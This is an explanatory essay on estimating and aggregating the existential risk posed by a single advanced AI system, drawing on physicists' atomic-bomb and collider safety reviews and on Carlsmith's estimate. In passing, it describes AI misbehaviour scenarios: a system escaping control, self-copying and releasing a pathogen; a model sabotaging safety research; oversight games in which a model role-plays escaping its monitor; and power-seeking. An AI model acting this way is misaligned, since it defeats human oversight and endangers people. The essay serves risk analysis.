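# The chance that one advanced AI system causes an existential catastrophe: estimating it, adding it up over many deployments, and weighing it against the benefits

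## What is being estimated, and in what units

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Philosophers have written about it systematically since the early 2000s, and scientists and company executives now publicly estimate its probability. The best-known estimates are for AI as a whole, but a company about to train or release a particular system faces the narrower question of how likely that system is to cause such a catastrophe through its own actions. "System" here means one trained AI model together with the software and safeguards around it. A probability for one system means little until the estimator has specified which outcomes and causal routes count, and whether the figure is per model, per running copy, per deployment or per year. Those choices can change the figure by several orders of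 magnitude.

### Which outcomes count

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. This definition follows the philosophers Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept in a 2002 article, and Toby Ord. It covers more than extinction because other outcomes worry people about as much, though extinction alone would be easier to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples, including a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns, and an oppressive regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. Her working approach is to count any event that is roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

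*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, names three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people might stay alive and even prosper, but they would have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

An existential catastrophe must be permanent, so a disaster could kill billions and still not count as one if the survivors can rebuild. Writers usually call the lesser events "catastrophic", though they don't agree where that category starts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word when a disaster affects about a tenth of the world's population. Under either usage, the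 probability of a catastrophe is an upper bound, possibly a very loose one, on the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

The definition also contains a value judgement. Suppose AI systems replaced humanity and went on to live rich and happy lives. Greaves points out that, from an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential, on the stated assumption that it would also end humanity's future prospects. So two people could agree completely about what a system is likely to do and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

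### Direct and contributory risk

Direct risk is the probability that a given system causes an existential catastrophe through its own actions. For example, a system might escape its developer's control, copy itself to outside computers, and arrange the release of an engineered pathogen that kills everyone.

Contributory risk is the amount by which a system raises the probability of a later catastrophe caused by something else. For example, a model that never harms anyone itself might skew some results in a company's safety research, by design or by mistake, so that a more dangerous successor passes its tests.

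The second sort already features in company documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI developer published in February of that year, describes a threat it calls sabotage: a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophe. As an example of a very large effect, Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. To see what that means, suppose the later catastrophe has a probability of 2%. Sabotage of this size would take it to 3%, which adds one percentage point. If the chance that the sabotage happens at all is 1 in 100, the model's contributory risk is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. (All the inputs except the 50% are invented for illustration.)

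A system's contributory risk can be worth worrying about even when its direct risk is practically zero. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely but may not be an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push states towards weapons that would. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that ordinary AI can also be a risk factor, for example by feeding an arms race between states. Misuse is a contributory risk too. When a model helps a terrorist build a weapon, it may be following its instructions perfectly, and the terrorist causes the harm.

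With contributory risk, it is hard to know which causal chains to count. Greaves gives the example of helping a stranger across the road, which could affect who meets whom and which people come to exist, and so lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later. One solution she discusses is to count only causal chains that are reasonably predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions. Some restriction like this seems necessary for AI too, because otherwise every product would count as contributing to every later disaster, and nobody could estimate by how much.

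### How this differs from p(doom)

"P(doom)" is shorthand for someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, collects several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton between 10% and 20%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton describes such estimates as wild guesses.

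The estimates differ partly because the speakers disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different things. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than any of these.

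The developer needs to know the per-system risk, which is the direct risk from one system over its whole period of use. Even a carefully defined p(doom) doesn't provide this, because it covers every AI system that anyone builds, over a period that speakers often leave unstated, and includes misuse as well as loss of control. A p(doom) of 10% could describe a world with a thousand systems that each carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, or one where a single system carries the entire 10% risk and the rest are harmless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate is also for all advanced AI, so it needs restating before a developer can apply it to a single system.

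### Sudden and gradual routes

The definition of direct risk fits some AI scenarios better than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

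Her illustration of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Synthetic propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and then power grids, surveillance has worn away trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where emissions that look minor individually add up to a significant total.

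If existential risk were purely accumulative, every developer could truthfully report a direct risk near zero for each model it runs, even if civilisation were heading towards collapse. Only estimates of contributory risk could reflect the danger, and each system's contribution might be too small to measure.

Sienicki and Sienicki approach the same problem through probability accounting, and this needs the notion of conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance that a person drowns this year is small; the chance that they drown given that their boat has sunk is much larger. Write C for a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E for reaching any of the three existential endpoints. Then

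P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The first term covers existential outcomes in worlds where the catastrophe happens. The second covers existential outcomes in worlds where it doesn't, such as a slow handover of decisions to machines that eventually becomes impossible to reverse. With made-up numbers, if C has a probability of 2% and one such catastrophe in ten proves permanent, the first term is 0.2%. If the second term is 0.1%, the total is 0.3%, and an estimator who leaves out the second term, in effect assuming it is zero, would miss a third of the total.

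This split differs from Kasirzadeh's, although the two look similar. Her accumulative scenario ends with a trigger and a collapse, so it would normally fall under the first term. Gradual disempowerment without any collapse falls under the second.

Conditional probabilities can also mislead when read alone. Suppose a new safeguard halves the probability of C, from 2% to 1%, but stops only catastrophes that humanity would have survived anyway. P(E given C) then doubles, from 10% to 20%, even though the existential risk is unchanged and catastrophes are less likely.

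### Probability and expected harm

People also use "risk" to mean expected value, which is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. In Kasirzadeh's example, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people sounds small, but it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

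### Per model, per copy, per deployment, per year

Suppose a developer trains one model, runs 50,000 copies of it, and uses it in 1,000 separate deployments over two years. A copy is one running instance of the model, and a deployment is a use of the model for a stated purpose and period. What a risk of "1 in 10,000" means then depends heavily on the unit. That risk might sound tolerable over the model's whole working life, but the same risk for each deployment could mean close to a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe overall.

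*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that American aviation rules use failures per flight-hour and British nuclear rules use risk per plant-year. AI has no agreed unit, and the right choice is less obvious. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur each year, like an asteroid strike, from risks that come from a one-time event, like the invention of a new technology. Advanced AI could plausibly pose either kind. A yearly rate is about right if the danger comes from long exposure to slightly unreliable systems, but it makes little sense if the danger comes from switching on a new kind of system for the first time.

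A model's risk also depends on the conditions of its deployment, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual risk monitoring, treats it that way. The same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are presumably less dangerous in a chat interface than with administrator access to a company's servers.

A risk figure also depends on which hazards it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times as large as each old one, but the permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

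The unit changes even among one company's reports. Anthropic's February 2026 report assesses the company's activities as a whole and separates the risk the company adds from the industry-wide risk. In April, Anthropic published a report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. The misalignment analysis in the August report is about expected total harm from a set of covered models, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. There may be good reasons for each choice, but readers can't infer a trend by comparing the three conclusions directly.

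### Adding it up

Cumulative risk is the probability that at least one of many systems or deployments causes the catastrophe. The simplest way to calculate it starts from the chance that nothing happens. If each deployment has a risk p, it passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the deployments are independent, n of them all pass safely with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is whatever remains:

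1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per deployment (p) | 100 deployments | 1,000 deployments | 10,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

When the cumulative risk is small, it is close to the number of deployments times the risk of each one, so ten times as many deployments means about ten times the risk. As the cumulative risk gets larger, it grows more slowly. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per deployment, it passes 50% at around 6,900 deployments.

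Ten thousand deployments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going catastrophically wrong, give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophic deployments is one, if each could run its course regardless of the others. The probability is below 100% because some possible futures contain two or three failures, balanced by futures with none. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that expected losses add up whether or not their causes are independent, provided no loss is counted twice. Double counting is hard to avoid with extinction, since humanity can only be lost once.

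The formula assumes equal risks and independence, and neither holds for real AI systems. Unequal risks are easy to handle, because the estimator can multiply together each deployment's chance of passing safely and subtract the result from one. A lack of independence is harder to handle. Independence requires that a safe outcome in one deployment provides no information about the next, which is false when one developer runs a thousand copies of one model, because the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Each factor in the multiplication then has to be a conditional probability, the chance that this deployment passes safely given that all the earlier ones did. To calculate it, the estimator needs to know how strongly the systems tend to fail together, as well as the separate values of p.

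## Physicists' estimates before the first atomic test and the particle colliders

The closest precedents for estimating the risk from a single AI system come from physics. In the 1940s, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Around 2000, and again in 2008, physicists reviewed whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. In each case, the danger came from one planned activity that its managers could still call off, just as an AI developer can still decide not to train or release a model.

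### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, a small group of theorists in Berkeley were discussing the hydrogen bomb. They hoped that the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, worked on the problem and found ignition of the air "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski for a fuller calculation. Bethe recalled the episode in a 1991 interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

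Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported that calculation in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic test. They compared energy gains with energy losses. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which heats the nuclei around them and can make those fuse too. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to hold the radiation in. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out, however hot the bomb initially makes the air.

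Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. In one version, they assumed that nuclei react at the same high rate at all energies, even though their electric charges should keep slow ones apart. The energy losses still exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrinks as the air gets hotter. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) puts the factor at about 1,000 at 11 billion kelvin. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out that it falls to about 1.6 at the worst temperature, in a comment reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). But that temperature is above 100 billion kelvin, and a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions. A larger fireball would also lose energy faster, because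 escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy.

Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They also called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might have worldwide effects through its shock and radioactive contamination.

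Converting the safety factor of 1.6 into a probability would require estimates of the chance that some error in the analysis was big enough to reverse the balance and the chance that a bomb could create the necessary conditions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated neither, and later physicists checked the physics instead. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Gregory Breit's group redid the calculation at Teller's request, found some better ways to do it, and reached essentially the same conclusion. According to Wellerstein, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in the 1970s that igniting the ocean would take 20 times as much deuterium as the ocean contains and a weapon of 200 million megatons.

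### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known number from this episode comes from a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. It does not appear in the 1946 report. In a passage that Yiu reprints, Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the figures turned out "slightly less" and the project continued.

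Later accounts give different figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold as Buck's text, which has "three in one million". In both of his articles, Horgan writes that Compton calculated odds slightly below "one in three million", about a ninth of Buck's figure. A 2025 paper on AI oversight, discussed below, gives 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. These last two versions look like slips, since they don't match Buck's text.

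Even the correct version is weak evidence. It is Buck's paraphrase of a conversation about events some fourteen years earlier, and it claims both that Compton had a threshold and that somebody calculated a risk just below it. The second claim is hard to believe. Kent found no basis for a probability in the 1946 analysis. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, where the figure came from. Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations, and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him.

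Kent still thinks Compton probably said something like this, because Compton never corrected such a damaging story in print, though he lived only three more years. If so, the number is weak evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, and it is no evidence of the actual risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Accepting that risk is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same article, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so the benefit Compton reportedly had in mind no longer applied.

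Bethe's wording also changed. Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Decades later he wrote that it was "simply impossible", and not a matter of probabilities. Wellerstein suspects that by the time of the 1991 interview Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. The physics seems to justify the later, stronger wording, but a manager deciding in July 1945 had less of that physics to go on.

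### Cosmic rays as natural trials

The collider physicists had a kind of evidence that was not available for the bomb. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. As it prepared to start up in 1999, press stories about black holes led to a safety review, an episode retold in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study. The reviewers were Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, and they considered three disasters:

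- A collision could create a small black hole that swallows the Earth.
- It could tip empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.
- It could make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

They had theoretical arguments against all three. For example, a strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely things were all true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, the lumps have a negative charge, and a collider can make them.

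Physicists could also use natural collisions to estimate the risk from colliders. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been hitting one another, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. Suppose each collision has the same small chance q of causing a disaster, and N natural collisions have happened without one. If q were much larger than 1/N, a disaster would almost certainly have happened already. So q is probably not much above 1/N, and a collider that makes n collisions has a total risk of at most about n/N. For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put n at 2 × 10^11 over RHIC's ten-year life and took N to be about 10^47, from earlier work by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. The risk is then at most about 2 × 10^-36.

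This bound is slightly less firm than it looks. If q is exactly 1/N, all N collisions have a 37% chance of passing harmlessly, so survival is only weak evidence against that value. A bound with 95% confidence has to be about three times higher. This correction makes no difference at 10^-36, but it would if N were a few dozen.

A more serious problem is that the natural collisions have to resemble the artificial ones. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates is moving fast and may break up before it can do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave something nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode, so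 the observed rate of supernovae limits how many such strangelets there can be. But a strangelet that decayed after about a ten-millionth of a second would not survive long enough to reach a star, while one made at RHIC might still have time to do damage. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both the lunar and the supernova bounds, and in the revised version of their review they based the case for safety on theory.

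The 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, used the same approach with larger numbers. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun. They dealt with the speed problem by working through the possibilities for a small black hole:

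1. Standard theory predicts that it would evaporate almost at once, although no experiment has detected this effect directly.
2. If it were stable and electrically charged, the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of black holes like it, and both are still here.
3. If it were stable and neutral, its growth would depend on how many dimensions space-time has at very small scales. With seven or more, it would take billions of years to do any harm.
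4. With five or six it could grow quickly, but then cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. Astronomers see many old stars of both kinds.

After the LHC debate, Sokolov and Pshirkov applied the method to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy (*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, 2016).

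### How small does a bound have to be?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the RHIC reviewers had interpreted their bounds. Dar and colleagues had bounded the risk at 1 in 50 million over ten years of running, and described this main bound as "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The table shows the same calculation for other RHIC bounds he discusses.

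| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate, fast destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernova rate, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

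Kent then asked whether the American government would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thought it clearly would not have, whatever the scientific benefits. If societies are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, even without counting future generations. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But this is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and he would have needed to explain why it fails here.

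The reviewers had also overstated what their bounds showed. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. A bound of 1 in 50 million per decade is 1 in 500 million per year. Over 500 million years, that adds up to about one expected catastrophe, so the bound was compatible with RHIC probably destroying the Earth in that time. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the claim after Kent criticised it. By then, on Kent's understanding, the government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original version.

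None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. An upper bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) lists ways for the bounds to fail but leaves the theoretical arguments untouched. Kent objected that the reviewers had presented the empirical bounds as sufficient by themselves. To test whether a bound is sufficient, he proposed asking whether people would be happy to go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly as large as the bound.

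The test is a good one for colliders. It is too strict as a general rule, because an activity with no natural trials and no settled theory has no bound below 100%, and nobody could ever start it. Kent accepts that benefits might justify a small risk, but says that the physicists should then have argued for that openly instead of calling the risk negligible. He is less sympathetic to the "asteroid test", which some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed. Under this test an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why one danger that people cannot avoid should justify adding another that they can. (How regulators set limits in nuclear power and other industries is a separate matter.)

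### Only survivors can look

The argument from natural trials has another weakness, which affects the most impressive of the bounds. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming and nobody would be left to record it. Every observer will therefore find that it hasn't happened in their part of the universe, whether it is very rare or quite common. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives the extreme example that space around a typical planet might undergo vacuum decay every 10,000 years, and the Earth's inhabitants might just have been extraordinarily lucky.

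For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom could mostly repair the argument by using objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. Mercury, Mars and the other planets have survived, as have many stars over 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay would leave no one alive to notice, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to produce observers late in the universe's history, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From estimates of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural events would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often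 as colliders would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided their rate by 1,000 and got a risk from colliders of at most 1 in a trillion per year.

Kent disagreed again in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that the Earth's formation date is informative only if the catastrophe could also have struck before the Earth existed. An asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. This objection has less force against the extended version of the paper, in which Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date specifically to bound vacuum decay, which could wipe out a region of space at any time. Kent's other objection seems harder to answer. On the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural events are only 10 times as frequent as artificial ones, not 1,000 times. A bound of 1 in a trillion would require showing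 that the chance of those assumptions being right is tiny compared with 1 in a trillion, and nobody had shown this.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Kent's last point applies to any very small risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned it into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound: its theory and its model of the situation are good enough for the purpose, and its calculations are correct. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these cases don't overlap, so

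P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The other term splits in the same way, which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X|A). Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

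P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the experts refined their calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, mentioned a figure of less than 10^-40 for the collider in a talk. That figure also assumes the physics is right, so a decision-maker can learn almost nothing about the total from it.

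Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction anyway. They also counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC's safety. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. High stakes don't guarantee accuracy. In the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

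The other input, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate, and it matters just as much. Keeping the rest of the example the same:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Breit's group improved on the 1946 ignition analysis without finding any danger, and Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the collider arguments but still estimated a very small risk. In the Castle Bravo test, however, a flawed analysis led to a wrong conclusion. A handful of cases like these can't establish whether to use 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so the formula is more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing a final number. Ord and colleagues largely accept this. For the LHC, they supposed that society would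 tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the LHC to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume that without a further argument.

Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a middling probability as raise it. But it can raise an estimate of 1 in a billion far more than it can lower it, because that estimate is already close to zero. The formula matters most for claims that a risk is tiny, since a moderately high estimate hardly changes, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%.

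Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one is just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders and bombs needed a review because there was a proposed mechanism by which they could cause a catastrophe.

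The practical remedy for a possibly flawed safety argument is to have several that could fail separately. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only once in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000, a double failure adds only 1 in a billion to the total risk. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black hole analysis because each of its arguments covers cases where the previous one fails. But such arguments are seldom fully independent. Kent points out that the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC depended on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could have undermined both the cosmic-ray and the theoretical arguments.

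### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed estimating the same kind of number for superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that such a system escapes human control. They hope that better estimates will inform policy, as Compton's supposedly informed the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test. The paper gives Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, in a story it calls apocryphal. An AI company could in principle compute a system's Compton constant before switching it on.

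Their experiments measured how well weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, using four games in which a "Guard" model tries to stop a "Houdini" model from getting past it, for example by spotting a hidden flaw in computer code. In one game, Wargames, the models role-play in writing at a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI instructed to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the AI got out. They fitted curves to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a gap that large gives the weaker player about a 1 in 11 chance. They allowed for chains of oversight, in which each supervised model then supervises a stronger one.

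The estimated success rate was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for the code game, 13.5% for a social deduction game and 51.7% for debate. The headline figure comes from the failure rates for the first two, which are about 90% each.

At best, the games measure how often an escape attempt succeeds, because the Houdini models were instructed to win. They don't measure how likely a system is to make an attempt, so the result is not a 90% chance of catastrophe. Escaping in a story is also much easier than escaping in reality, and a real escape need not end in existential catastrophe. To use invented numbers, a system with a 1% chance of trying to escape, a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe once free would pose a risk of 0.09%, or roughly 1 in 1,100. The result also depends heavily on the choice of game and rating gap. The debate figure of 51.7%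 is hardly better than a judge would achieve by picking sides at random. Engels and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing the games as simplified and saying that their method would estimate the Compton constant only in more realistic settings.

They also point out that if a company repeats such a gamble at regular intervals, with the same probability of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control shrinks exponentially, as in the cumulative risk formula above. With a 1% risk per trial and one trial a month, the chance falls below 50% in just under six years.

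Compton's name is an odd choice for this constant, since nobody can show that he based his number on a calculation. The collider reviews would be a better model, but they relied on settled theory and natural trials, and AI developers have neither. Konopinski and his colleagues didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew how hot electrons radiate and could set an upper limit on the fusion rate. AI developers have no comparable theory for working out from a model's training what the model will try to do, or for setting an upper limit on what it could achieve. They also have no natural trials to draw on, whereas cosmic rays had produced collisions like those in the collider experiments countless times before anyone built a collider. How much reassurance developers can take from the models they have already released is a different question, because each new model is more capable than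 the last.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing AI risk, treats the gap between AI and engineering as one of degree, because risk managers often have to work with contested expert judgement. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. That comparison seems fair, but the gap between AI and the colliders is much wider, and it affects both terms of Ord's formula. Without settled theory or natural trials, an AI developer has no solid basis for a very small P(X|A) and little reason to think the argument behind it is sound.

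## Joe Carlsmith's estimate for all advanced AI, restated for one system

Without settled theory or natural trials, anyone who estimates the risk from AI has to rely largely on judgement. One way to discipline that judgement is to break the path to catastrophe into steps, guess the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

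### The six premises

A system with almost any long-term objective has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, because these help achieve it. If nobody intended the objective, people will try to stop the system, and it has a reason to resist. Carlsmith limits his argument to what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

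Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
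| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.051, or about 5%.

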